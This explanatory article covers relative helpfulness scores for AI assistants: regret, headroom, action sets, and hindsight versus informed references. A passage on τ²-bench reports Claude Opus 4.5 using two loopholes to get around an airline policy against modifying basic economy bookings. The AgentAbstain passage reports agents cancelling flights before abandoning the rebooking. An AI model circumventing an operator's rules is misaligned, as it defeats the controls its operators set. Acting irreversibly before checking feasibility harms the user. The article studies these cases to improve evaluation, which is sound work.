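# Scoring an AI assistant's helpfulness relative to the best and worst actions available to it

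## What a relative score of helpfulness measures

A relative score of helpfulness rates an AI assistant by where its result falls between two other results for the same task. The better one, which scores 1, is meant to be the best the assistant could have achieved. The worse one, which scores 0, might be the result of doing nothing or of taking the most harmful action available. A result halfway between the two scores 0.5.

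A relative score is useful because tasks differ in what anyone could achieve on them. Suppose an assistant rebooks a traveller after a cancelled flight, and the traveller arrives nine hours late. The assistant did very well if a storm had shut the airport for most of the day, but badly if another flight with free seats left within the hour. A score based only on lateness would be the same in both cases. If such scores are averaged, an assistant given easy cases can look better than one given hard cases, even if it chose worse among the options it had.

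Robotics researchers encountered this problem before chat assistants were common. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (Freedman, Levine and colleagues, 2020) compares helping someone move one large piece of furniture across a room with helping to load a roomful onto a truck. A robot can save far more effort on the second job, so the effort saved reflects the size of the job as well as the quality of the help. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reason for not relying on absolute rewards alone in RegretBench, its test of how well assistants ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Requests vary in how ambiguous they are and in how much a question helps.

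### The terms, on one example

An airline cancels a traveller's flight, and an assistant has to deal with it. The evaluator records how many hours late the traveller arrives, so lower is better. If the assistant does nothing, the traveller arrives 24 hours late. The best available rebooking would cut the delay to 4 hours, and the worst available action would extend it to 72. The assistant makes a booking that gets the traveller there 9 hours late.

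A utility is a number for how good a result is for the person the assistant is helping. Here it is the number of hours late with the sign reversed, so the assistant's booking has a utility of −9 and the best booking a utility of −4. The action set is the set of actions, or whole courses of action, that the evaluator counts as available to the assistant on the task. In this example it contains the possible rebookings, the blunder that loses three days, and doing nothing. A policy is a rule that fixes what the assistant does in each situation it may meet, such as "take the seat with the earliest arrival, and if it sells out before the payment clears, take the next earliest". An evaluator scores an action when watching one booking, and a policy when testing the assistant on hundreds of travellers.

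The upper reference is the result that scores 1, here 4 hours late. The lower reference is the result that scores 0, which for now is the result of doing nothing, 24 hours late. The 20 hours between them are the headroom, which is how much the assistant's choice could matter on this task.

Regret is the upper reference minus what the assistant achieved, in the units of the outcome. In utilities, that is −4 − (−9), or 5 hours. The term comes from decision theory and does not imply that anyone feels regret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives the usual definition for a single action in a known situation, as the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken. Regret is therefore zero when no alternative would have done better. An assistant can also lose value because it did not know the situation, and the paper separates that loss from the loss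 due to a poor choice. Normalized regret is regret divided by headroom, here 5/20, or 0.25.

### The formula

The general formula is

score = (achieved − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

With the example's utilities, the score is (−9 + 24) / (−4 + 24) = 15/20 = 0.75, so the assistant delivered three quarters of the available improvement. The score always equals one minus the normalized regret, because normalized regret is the fraction of the available improvement that the assistant did not deliver.

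The formula also works directly on measures where smaller numbers are better. For hours late, it gives (9 − 24) / (4 − 24) = −15/−20 = 0.75. "Upper" must still mean the better result, even when that is the smaller number. An evaluator who uses 24 as the upper value and 4 as the lower one gets 5/20 = 0.25, which is the normalized regret, not the relative score.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, considers simpler alternatives to dividing by the headroom. Plain regret changes with the units. For the same behaviour, 5 hours of regret becomes 300 when the evaluator counts minutes. Dividing regret by the best achievable value fixes this, but the answer then depends on where the scale starts. If the evaluator of the flight booking counts lateness from four hours after the scheduled arrival, the best booking is 0 hours late, the assistant's is 5 and doing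 nothing is 20. Regret divided by the best result was 5/4 on the old scale, but on the new one it is 5/0, which is undefined. The relative score is (5 − 20) / (0 − 20), still 0.75.

Turner therefore defines "proportional regret" as the difference between the best policy's value and the given policy's value, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies' values. Turner proves that it stays the same when the rewards are rescaled or a constant is added to them. This is normalized regret with the worst policy as the lower reference.

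The published measure most similar to the flight score is Freedman and colleagues' normalized helpfulness. They take the cost of the task when the person works alone, subtract the cost when the person and robot work together, and divide by the largest reduction in cost the two could have achieved. This is the general formula expressed in costs, with the person working alone as the lower reference.

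They also define a "relative helpfulness", which is a different quantity despite the similar name. It divides the saving by the whole cost of working alone. In their illustration, a person needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie alone and six with a robot, so the relative helpfulness is 3/9, or 33%. In the flight example, it would be 15/24, about 0.63. Even the best booking would get only 20/24, about 0.83, because the upper reference is in effect a cost of zero, an arrival exactly on time, which no available booking could achieve. This is a sensible measure of how much of the burden the assistant lifted, but as a measure of how well the assistant used its options, it penalizes the assistant for the lack of an on-time flight.

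### Outcome, added value and relative score

People ask three different questions about an assistant's help, often in the same breath. How good was the result? How much did the assistant add, compared with having no assistant? And how much of what was possible did it deliver? For the flight the answers are 9 hours late, 15 hours saved, and 0.75. (The 15 hours assume that a traveller without an assistant would simply have waited. One who would have found a decent seat alone gained less.)

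The kitchen simulations of Freedman and colleagues show how the outcome, the robot's contribution and its normalized helpfulness can differ. In a tidy kitchen, the simulated person needs 10 steps to make a blueberry pie alone and 6 with the robot. In a cluttered kitchen, the person needs 16 steps alone and 8 with the robot. The outcome is better in the tidy kitchen, but the robot saves more steps in the cluttered one, 8 compared with 4. Its normalized helpfulness is 1 in both kitchens because both joint plans are the best possible.

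Trials of AI commonly call added value "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change in human performance attributable to AI access, but avoids the word as a main label because it suggests an improvement that the evidence does not always show. Added value also depends on who gets the help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the value of information to argue that an AI system can be worth a lot to a novice but almost nothing to an expert who already knows what it would tell them, so the system's standalone value is the wrong measure of its value as an assistant.

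*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) shows how far outcome and added value can diverge in practice as measures of help. Riedl and Weidmann analysed the answers of 667 people to 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. Alone, people got 55.5% right. Help from the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, added an estimated 16 percentage points, and help from GPT-4o added 24. The most able users had the best results with AI, but the least able gained the most from it. Riedl and Weidmann note that the gains differ partly because someone who already answers nearly everything correctly has little left to gain. One way to account for this is to divide each gain by the room that was left for it.

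They report one such figure, for a second set of data in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI system and could not talk with it. On average, people with the advice did better than either the people or the AI alone. However, they realized only 21–38% of the gain possible under oracle selection, a benchmark in which someone picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it.

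*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reports a similar case, with the same two language models and a set-up so similar that the data may well overlap. Workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with help, a gain of about 21 points. Those helped by GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, but GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time on the same questions. These workers would have done better to accept every answer it gave them, which the gain alone doesn't show.

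A good outcome can also fall well short of the best one available. In *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), AI systems plan trips for a simulated user who sets firm requirements and also asks for the best plan by some measure, such as the lowest price. The models met the requirements on 70–90% of tasks but found a plan near the best available on only 20–60%. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may do better, but a pass mark for meeting the requirements still cannot detect the gap between an acceptable plan and the best one. *COMPASS* counts a plan as near the best if it ranks in the top 5% or 10% of all acceptable plans. This is not quite a relative score, because if one fare is far below all the others, the second-ranked plan may still give up most of the saving.

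RegretBench reports all the quantities side by side. A simulated user has one meaning in mind, and the assistant may ask questions before it commits to an answer. The assistant's reward is 1 for finding the right meaning, minus penalties for the length of its messages and for useless questions. The upper reference is a planning program that works within the benchmark's model of the conversation, and the lower reference is the best answer without asking anything. Ta and colleagues found that GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the right meaning almost equally often, 79.3% and 79.5% of the time. GPT 4.1 had a reward of 0.66 and a normalized regret of 0.58, which is a relative score of 0.42. Llama 4 Scout had a reward of 0.44 and a normalized regret of 0.97, which is a relative score of 0.03.

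Most of that contrast comes from the choice of utility, since Llama 4 Scout asked more questions and the utility penalizes asking. Dividing by headroom shows that the 0.44, which looks middling, is hardly better than the result of answering at once. A third model, K2-Think V2, found the right meaning 74% of the time, but at such length that its normalized regret was 8.75, which is a relative score of −7.75. A relative score falls below 0 whenever an assistant does worse than the lower reference. It can also exceed 1, which means that the upper reference was not the best achievable result.

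### What the evaluator must decide first

The formula is simple, and nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the two references. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, argues that any estimate of headroom is specific to the permitted information, action set and measure of success used. The test case was an investment program in a simulated market with hidden good and bad spells. Perfect knowledge of the spells seemed to add almost nothing, 0.07 ± 0.08 on a standard measure of return for risk, when the evaluation allowed only switching between two fixed portfolios. When it allowed a separate portfolio for each kind of spell in the same market, that knowledge added 0.28 ± 0.08.

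Before the formula yields a number, then, an evaluator of the rebooking assistant has to decide:

1. What counts as a good result for the traveller. Hours late leaves out the fare, and an evaluator who cares about the fare has to build it into the utility.
2. Which actions belong in the action set, and whether a train or a different airline is among them.
3. What the assistant could have known when it chose, as opposed to what became clear only in hindsight.
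4. How to estimate the best achievable result when nobody can try every option.
5. Which result scores 0. With doing nothing as the zero the booking scores 0.75, and with the worst available action as the zero it scores about 0.93.
6. Whether to score each action separately or the whole sequence from cancellation to arrival.
7. What to do with tasks where the headroom is very small or zero, so that the formula divides by almost nothing.
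8. Which absolute figures to report beside the score, so that a reader can tell 0.75 of twenty hours from 0.75 of twenty minutes.

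## Listing the actions available to the assistant

The upper reference is the best result among the listed actions, so whoever writes the list also decides what earns a perfect score. Suppose three evaluators judge the booking that got the traveller in 9 hours late instead of 24. The first lists only flights on the airline that cancelled, and none with seats left arrives less than 9 hours late, so the booking earns a perfect score. The second lists flights on any airline, the best of which arrives 4 hours late. The third adds trains, one of which arrives 2 hours late.

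| Action set | Best result | Headroom | Regret | Score of the 9-hour booking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One airline | 9 hours late | 15 hours | 0 hours | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| Any airline | 4 hours late | 20 hours | 5 hours | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Airlines and trains | 2 hours late | 22 hours | 7 hours | 15/22 = 0.68 |

All three scores are correct, but each suits a different party. The 1.00 means that the assistant did as well as possible with one airline's remaining seats, which is what an airline wants to know about its own customer-service assistant. A travel agency that sells every airline's tickets would want the 0.75. The 0.68 best reflects the interest of the traveller, who wants to arrive and may not care how.

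### Tests of availability

An evaluator can choose among such lists by applying four tests to each action. Can the assistant's tools carry it out? Do the user and the operator (the business that deploys the assistant) permit it? Is there enough time and computing power for it? Could this particular model have managed it? Each added test can shorten the list, and it also changes what the score measures.

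If an action only has to be technically possible to be listed, the score measures how well the assistant used its tools. An assistant connected to a single airline's reservation system cannot book a train, so booking one is not on the list. But the list may well include cancelling a stranger's reservation to free a seat, which is one reason to add other requirements.

Evaluators sometimes get even this test wrong. τ-bench is a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated customers, such as rebooking a flight. Princeton HAL, which runs a public leaderboard of AI agents, warns on its *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks that 24 of the 50 have known faults, and it offers a cleaned version with the other 26. Some of the discarded tasks referred to dates already in the past, so no action could have met the request. Others had answer keys that required something the airline's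 policy forbade, such as cancelling a flight that the agent had no right to cancel. An evaluator who used those keys as the upper reference would assign regret to the assistant for obeying the rules.

If an action must also be permitted to be listed, the score measures help within the rules, and the evaluator has to decide what the rules are. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes a case from the airline section of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The policy prohibited changes to basic economy reservations, and the correct response under the grading was to refuse them. Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways around the policy and lost marks for both. It cancelled the reservation and made a new one, which it did not count as a modification. It also upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then changed the flight.

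Whether loopholes belong in the action set depends on whether the set follows the letter of the policy or its purpose. Refusing was the right action given the policy's purpose, but far from the best one its wording allowed. On Anthropic's corrected version of the section, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% instead of 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% instead of 70%, so two models that had looked equal were now about ten points apart. The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes may not explain all of the change. Anthropic also found that the use of loopholes stopped once the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by writing each rule in terms of the outcome it is meant to prevent.

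Some actions take more time or computation than the assistant has. An assistant that checked every connection through every airport might find the 4-hour itinerary only after the seat was gone. The evaluator can leave such actions off the list, or keep them and subtract a penalty for the time and computation from their utility. RegretBench combines the two approaches by allowing at most five turns of questions and penalizing long messages.

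The assistant and the upper reference need the same thinking budget, or the assistant loses marks because it was allowed less thinking. The size of this effect varies. When Anthropic raised Claude Opus 4.5's thinking budget from 64,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to 128,000, its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of tasks done by typing commands to a computer, rose from 57.8% to 59.3%. That difference is not much larger than the reported margins of error.

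The test of ability, which limits the list to actions the model can carry out, changes the score most because it makes the upper reference depend on the model being tested. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) defines a score of this kind, in which the lower reference is the expected result of acting at random and the upper reference is the best expected result among policies with the model's level of ability.

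It is hard to find out what a model could have done but didn't do. Everitt and colleagues break a task into parts and test each part alone. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its height measurements have random errors, but it can repeat them to get a better estimate. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record how far off it is. Then they simulate 10,000 attempts by a builder who makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. They use the average height of those towers as the upper reference.

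Most of the models performed below their own ability. They measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. The models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may behave differently, but the study shows clearly that the score rewards models for using the skills they have. No model performed perfectly on a task that involved planning and building, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect at the building step in isolation but no better than the others on the whole task.

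Listing only the actions an assistant is able to find helps show whether a model is holding back, but it is a poor way to measure help. An assistant that could never have found anything better than the 9-hour booking scores 1.00 for it, even if the 4-hour flight was available. A more capable assistant that made the same booking would score 0.75, although the traveller arrives at the same time. To score helpfulness, the evaluator would normally list the actions that the tools, rules and budget allow, and use the ability test separately to find out why an assistant fell short.

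### Asking, refusing and doing nothing

The list of an assistant's actions has to include asking the user a question, refusing, and doing nothing, as well as the bookings, cancellations and other changes to the world that people tend to think of. Otherwise, when the sensible response to a task is to hold back, a harmful action becomes the upper reference, and an assistant that takes it scores 1.

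*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents hold back when they should. The tasks in a pair differ in one detail. The agent should carry out the request in one version but not in the other, where, for example, a parameter is missing, the evidence conflicts, or the agent lacks a tool it needs. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. Several labs have released stronger models since then.

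One of Liu and colleagues' examples is similar to the running example. A user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some models cancelled the flight first, then found no suitable seat and told the user that the rebooking had failed. The refusal was correct but came after the damage. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, which they call post-hoc abstention.

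"Refuse" is too coarse an entry for an action set. Refusing before the cancellation and refusing after it leave the traveller in very different positions, so the evaluator should list them as separate actions, each with its own utility. Refusing and silently doing nothing should also be listed separately. Liu and colleagues give no credit to an agent that just stops partway, and the traveller has reason to agree, because someone who is told that the assistant cannot help can still ring the airline. *AgentAbstain* marks each response only as right or wrong, so it cannot show how bad each error is. A relative score can show this if the action set includes the better alternative.

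The utility of asking a question depends on the answer and on what the assistant does next, so the question has to be listed as part of a longer course of action, such as "ask whether the traveller would accept a train, then book the earliest acceptable arrival".

### How the attainable value depends on the set

Alzahrani gives a compact notation for this dependence. Let I be the information a policy may use, A the action set, and J(π) the value of a policy π by whatever measure of success the evaluator has chosen. Let Π(I, A) be the collection of all policies that use only information in I and take only actions in A. The attainable value is

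J\*(I, A) = sup J(π), over all policies π in Π(I, A)

where "sup", the supremum, is the highest value that these policies reach or come as close as one likes to reaching. With the information held fixed, the three action sets in the flight example have attainable values of −9, −4 and −2.

The attainable value never falls when either the information or the action set grows. If I₂ contains everything in I₁, and A₂ contains everything in A₁, then any policy in Π(I₁, A₁) is also in Π(I₂, A₂), because it uses only information in I₁ and takes only actions in A₁. The best policy in Π(I₂, A₂) is therefore at least as good as the best in Π(I₁, A₁), so J\*(I₁, A₁) ≤ J\*(I₂, A₂).

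The argument assumes that a policy can ignore whatever it does not need. This holds for an extra train in the timetable but can fail for information. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) presents 60 small puzzle worlds in which an agent reads some records and then travels back in time to make changes, usually just one. Whatever the agent has read stays true. In one world, a dance takes place only if a dragon's head was loaded onto a van, and a photograph taken after the van left may show the head still on its stand. An agent that sees the head there in the photograph can no longer go back and load it. Looking at the photograph first lowers the best achievable chance of success from 100% to 30%.

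Alzahrani's result still holds, because a policy that can look at the photograph can also choose not to. But it would be a mistake to add the photograph's contents to I without changing A, since looking enlarges I and shrinks A. This can happen without time travel. Zhang mentions laboratory tests that use up the only sample, and read receipts, which show a sender that the recipient has opened the message. An evaluator whose assistant can trigger such effects should list looking things up as an action with consequences.

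Alzahrani measured the effect of widening the set in the simulated market with hidden good and bad spells. The measure of success was the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of its returns. A portfolio that beats the safe investment by 8% a year with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8. There were ten assets, and every policy faced the same trading costs and limits on how much it could hold and trade. Averages over 24 simulated histories gave four reference values, compared with 0.56 for the agent under test.

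| What the reference policy may do | What it uses | Sharpe ratio | Agent's regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold one fixed blend of two standard portfolios | no knowledge of the spells | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Switch between those two portfolios | the true spell | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Hold a different portfolio in each kind of spell | the true spell | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Follow the best path of holdings | hindsight | 1.28 | 0.72 |

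Alzahrani presents all four as references with perfect information, but the first makes no use of the spells and the last is chosen after the fact. The middle two are therefore the best to compare, because they have the same knowledge but different actions. Moving from one to the other raises the attainable value from 0.84 to 1.06 and the agent's regret from 0.28 to 0.50, even though the agent is unchanged.

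Some of these differences reflect how much risk each policy took. Alzahrani also compared each policy with a fixed blend that had the same maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak). The last three references beat their blends by 0.18, 0.38 and 0.62, so the pattern holds, while the agent was only 0.04 behind its blend. The agent's large shortfall against the first row therefore comes mostly from taking less risk.

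A fixed rule and a simple learning algorithm adjusted the agent's settings, and an optimization program chose the holdings. The agent contained no language model. The study is good evidence that an upper reference can change a lot when only the action set changes. It does not indicate how much the reference would change for a chat assistant, whose possible actions are much harder to list.

### Making free text countable

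An airline has a finite number of seats to sell, but its assistant can offer the same seat in countless wordings. No evaluator can score every possible message, so evaluators usually replace the messages with a finite set of options.

One way to list the actions is to group messages by meaning. In RegretBench, the assistant asks its questions in ordinary language. For each ambiguous request, Ta and colleagues have identified the few facts that separate the possible interpretations, such as whether the user means the male or the female contestant in a competition. Each fact gives one action, such as "ask about gender", and a program matches the assistant's question to the nearest action or marks it as unsupported. Because this reduces many wordings to one action, the benchmark's planning program can work through the list. However, its result is the best only among the listed actions. Ta and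 colleagues acknowledge that the matching may sometimes mark a useful question as unsupported, in which case the assistant is penalized for asking it.

A fixed menu of actions avoids the matching. Each of Zhang's worlds, for example, has two or three records to read and a short list of possible changes, so a program can compute the exact value of every step. For three of the models tested, these values showed that at least 97% of the regret under the time-travel rule came from the reading itself rather than from what the models did afterwards. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use a menu in *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference*. Their program directs several AI agents with hidden preferences by giving each an assignment from a finite set, such as how much to pay into a common pot. A planner that knows the true preferences can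 then find the best joint assignment, which serves as the upper reference. They report their results on open-ended dialogue separately, because there they could neither impose nor check the conditions their theory needs.

A fixed menu of actions can leave out what a language model is good at. *Propose, Don't Judge* (2026) tested this with agents that search for signals to guide investment. The agents could diagnose a problem either by choosing from a fixed menu or by writing their own diagnostic probes. Writing their own probes lowered regret by 0.388, 0.248 and 0.233 in three of the six model families that could be compared, and made no clear difference in the other three. For the three families that improved, an upper reference taken from the menu alone would have been too low.

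Sampling is less restrictive. The evaluator asks a model for several candidate actions and treats those as the set. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) uses a procedure of this type, in which a model compares three proposed next steps before any is carried out and picks the most promising. A step may include several tool calls, which the model has to assess as a unit. Sampling works for any kind of text, but it tends to miss good actions that the model rarely proposes. If a model proposes the best action one time in ten, three independent samples will miss it about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). And if the samples come from the assistant under test, the evaluator has in effect brought back the test of ability, because the assistant is compared only with what it already tends to do.

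None of these methods comes with a guarantee about what the shorter list leaves out. Zhou and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, supply one, for problems with the right structure. They compare a pharmacy, which cannot stock every drug and wants a small selection that includes something nearly ideal for each patient. They define the loss from using a subset as

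loss = best value in the full set − best value in the subset

In some cases the loss is exactly zero. Suppose every traveller cares only about delay and fare, each with a fixed weight. A flight whose delay and fare lie exactly halfway between those of two other flights can never beat both, because its value is the average of theirs, so the evaluator can remove it from the list. By the same reasoning, the evaluator needs to keep only the "extreme points", the flights that are not a blend of others.

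There may still be too many extreme points to list. An alternative is to list representative actions, chosen so that every action is within a small distance ε of one of them. If nearby actions have similar values, the expected loss is small, but the number of representatives grows roughly as (1/ε)ⁿ, where n is how many numbers describe each action. With ε = 0.1, the list has about a hundred representatives when n = 2 and about ten billion when n = 10.

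Zhou and Mannor cover only the regions where the best action is likely to be. They draw a case at random, find its best or nearly best action, add it to a subset of actions, and repeat. If a region contains the best action in more than 5% of cases, the chance that 100 independent draws all miss it is below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. They prove a bound on the resulting expected loss. This seems practical for rebookings because similar itineraries have similar value to a traveller. Raw text lacks that structure. "I have booked the seat" and "I have not booked the seat" are nearly identical strings with opposite meanings, so the evaluator would have to group messages by meaning before applying the method.

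### The objection that the score is arbitrary

If the same booking can score 1.00, 0.75 or 0.68, a sceptic may say that the score measures the evaluator's choices more than the assistant's. For example, an airline could advertise a perfect score for its assistant by leaving competitors' flights off the list of available actions.

The attainable value never falls as the set of actions grows, so the scores under a narrow set and a wide one bound the scores under every set in between. The booking must score between 0.68 and 1.00 under any list that includes all of the airline's own seats and contains nothing beyond airlines and trains. This requires the information and the lower reference to stay the same, and the assistant to have done better than the lower reference. If it did worse, its score is negative, and widening the set moves the score towards zero. With the fixed blend as the lower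 reference, Alzahrani's agent scores about −3.7 against the policy that switches between two portfolios and about −0.8 against the one with a portfolio for each kind of spell. When the lower reference is the worst available action, widening the set can change that reference too, and the bounds are no longer guaranteed.

On a single task, the choice of action set also cannot change which of two assistants scores higher, as long as both are scored against the same best and worst actions and there is a gap between those two. It can change which assistant has the higher average over several tasks. Suppose one assistant saves its first traveller 15 hours, as before, and saves a second traveller 10 of a possible 20 hours on a route without trains. Another assistant saves them 9 and 17 hours. If the first traveller's action set contains only one airline's flights, the average scores are 0.75 and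 about 0.73. Adding trains for the first traveller lowers the averages to 0.59 and 0.63, so the second assistant now scores higher.

So the sceptic is right about a score reported without its action set. If the evaluator declares the set before the test and reports results under a narrower and a wider one, readers can see how much the results depend on the choice. A comparison of two assistants is reasonably safe if their order stays the same across these sets. Otherwise, the evaluator has to justify one of the sets by saying whose question the score is meant to answer.

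A declared set can still omit actions that nobody thought of. If a list of rebookings had omitted Claude Opus 4.5's upgrade trick, an assistant that used it could have scored above 1. An evaluator who sees such a score should find out what the assistant did. If the action was legitimate, the evaluator should add it to the set and rescore every assistant on that task. If it broke a rule, the evaluator should report the violation separately, because otherwise the extra benefit to the traveller would count in the assistant's favour.

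## Deciding what the assistant could have known

After deciding which actions were available, an evaluator must decide what information may be used to identify the best one. Suppose the assistant books a connection through a northern airport and a storm then closes it. A connection through a southern airport would have got the traveller there ten hours sooner. The southern route was clearly better in hindsight, but whether the assistant should have known that depends on what the forecasts showed when it booked.

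The hindsight best is the best action for someone who knows how everything turned out, while the informed best is the best action for someone who knows only what the assistant could have known. An evaluator can use either as the upper reference, and the same action may look perfect against one and mediocre against the other.

### Why hindsight does at least as well

Suppose a storm will close one of the two airports, with equal probability, and no forecast shows which. A connection through the open airport arrives 4 hours late, and one through the closed airport arrives 14 hours late. Either booking is 9 hours late on average, so the assistant makes no mistake by picking either. Someone who knew which airport would close would always be 4 hours late, so the assistant's average regret relative to that person is 5 hours. If doing nothing (24 hours late) is the lower reference and that person's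 result is the upper one, the assistant's average score is 15/20 = 0.75. Its score on a single trip is 1.00 or 0.50, depending only on which airport closes.

The proof that hindsight can never do worse is short. Let U(a, s) be the utility of action a when the unknown facts turn out to be s. Whatever s is, the best action for that s does at least as well as any particular action a:

max U(b, s) over all actions b ≥ U(a, s)

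Averaging both sides over s preserves the inequality. Since it then holds for every a, it holds for the action with the highest average, which gives

E[max U(a, s)] ≥ max E[U(a, s)]

The left side is the average value of the best action in hindsight, and the right side is the value of the best action chosen in advance. In the storm example they are −4 and −9. They are equal only when one action is best in every possible case.

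Evidence narrows the gap. If the assistant had a forecast that was right 80% of the time, the informed best action would be to follow it, and the traveller would arrive 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = 6 hours late on average.

Decision theorists call the gap between the two sides the expected value of perfect information, because it is the most anyone should give up to learn the facts before choosing. In *Regret Equals Covariance*, Aldridge (2026) proves that this gap is never negative for a class of problems that includes choosing one option from a list, and gives an upper bound. For a list, the bound is the square root of the sum of the variances of the options' results. For the two connections, the bound is √(25 + 25), or about 7 hours, and the actual gap is 5 hours. An evaluator can use the bound to check whether the choice between the two references matters much on a task.

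The gap between the best result achievable with foresight and the best achievable without it can be large. *Fair Prophets* (2026) restates a 1977 result about someone who receives offers one at a time and must take or refuse each on the spot. A person who knows the odds of every offer can always get, on average, at least half as much as a prophet who sees all the offers in advance, and no higher fraction can be guaranteed in general. Suppose an airline offers the traveller a $100 voucher now, and there is a 10% chance of a $1,000 voucher later. Accepting and waiting are both worth $100 on average. The prophet waits only when the larger voucher is coming, so averages 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = $190. If getting no voucher scores 0 and matching the prophet's average scores 1, a traveller who makes no mistakes scores 100/190, or about 0.53.

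*Combinatorial Philosopher Inequalities* (2025) describes a newer line of work that replaces the prophet with a "philosopher", who has unlimited computing power but no foresight. The philosopher makes the best choice possible with the information available at the time, which is a strict standard for an assistant that can do only limited thinking.

Judging by hindsight also counts luck against the chooser, even over long runs. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, considers repeated choices among options whose losses are fair coin tosses. No method can expect to lose fewer than half the rounds. But with ten options and 1,000 rounds, the luckiest option will have lost only about 476 times, so the chooser has a regret of about 24 that no decision could have avoided. The textbook therefore prefers to compare the chooser with the option that is best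 on average. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) makes the same choice, partly because luck would otherwise obscure what the measure is meant to detect. After n rounds, regret against the luckiest option is generally of the order of √n, whereas a good method can keep its regret against the option that is best on average to the order of log n.

### When the unknown is what the person wants

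An assistant often knows enough about the world but doesn't know the person's goal. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies an assistant that watches someone pursue one of a finite set of goals but cannot see which. In the paper's helper-action model, each thing the person might do next has a matching helper action, such as opening a door before the person reaches it or offering a shortcut to a folder. If the help matches a step the person considers good, the person takes that step and gains a reward of 1. Otherwise the person carries on and loses nothing.

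An assistant that knows the person's goal can offer acceptable help at every step, so another assistant's regret relative to it is the number of that assistant's offers the person turns down.

Fern and colleagues analyse a simple policy. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done so far, and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighting each goal by its probability at the start. They prove that the average regret of this policy is at most the entropy of the goals, which is

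H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

where p(g) is the starting probability of goal g. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Eight equally likely folders have an entropy of 3 bits, so on average the person turns down at most three offers. If the person wants one folder half the time and the other seven equally often, the entropy falls to about 2.4. A thousand equally likely folders have only about 10 bits.

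The proof shows that each rejected offer at least halves the total probability of the goals on the list. If the offer suited goals with at least half of that probability, the rejection rules them all out. If it suited goals with less than half, so did the step the person took instead, because the policy always offers the help that suits the goals with the highest total probability. Only goals that fit the person's step stay on the list, so less than half of the probability remains. After n rejections, the list therefore has a total probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal never leaves the list, so p(g) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, which means n ≤ −log₂ p(g). Averaging over the goals shows that the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, however long the job is.

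Fern and colleagues also construct a case in which every assistant has substantial regret. The person makes three left-or-right choices that lead to one of eight equally likely goals. Each offer of help has an even chance of being right, so even the best assistant has an average regret of 1.5 out of 3. If giving no help is scored as 0, this assistant scores 0.5 relative to an assistant that knows the goal, and 1 relative to the best possible assistant that doesn't know the goal.

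The entropy bound holds only if wrong help is harmless. A mistaken rebooking can lose the traveller a seat, so the bound does not apply to the flight assistant.

### A reference that gets the same reports as the agent

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) applies the informed best to language models. The model orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes three weeks or more, flying one in costs $15, holding one costs $1 a week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Each week the model reads a report, may buy protection such as a fixed freight rate, writes down its reasons and places an order.

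Six hidden processes drive the costs: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight rates, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each moves between normal and troubled states with set probabilities, and the weekly report contains only symptoms. Some symptoms are misleading, since the supplier's scorecard is one grade better than it should be, and for one week a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like a real closure. The model's orders don't affect the hidden processes, so the model and both references can face the same troubles.

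The upper reference is a program that receives the same weekly reports as the model. It keeps a probability for every state of each hidden process and updates these with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. It then samples about 200 possible futures and chooses the action with the lowest average cost from a short list. The lower reference ignores the symptoms and tops up the stock to the same level every week.

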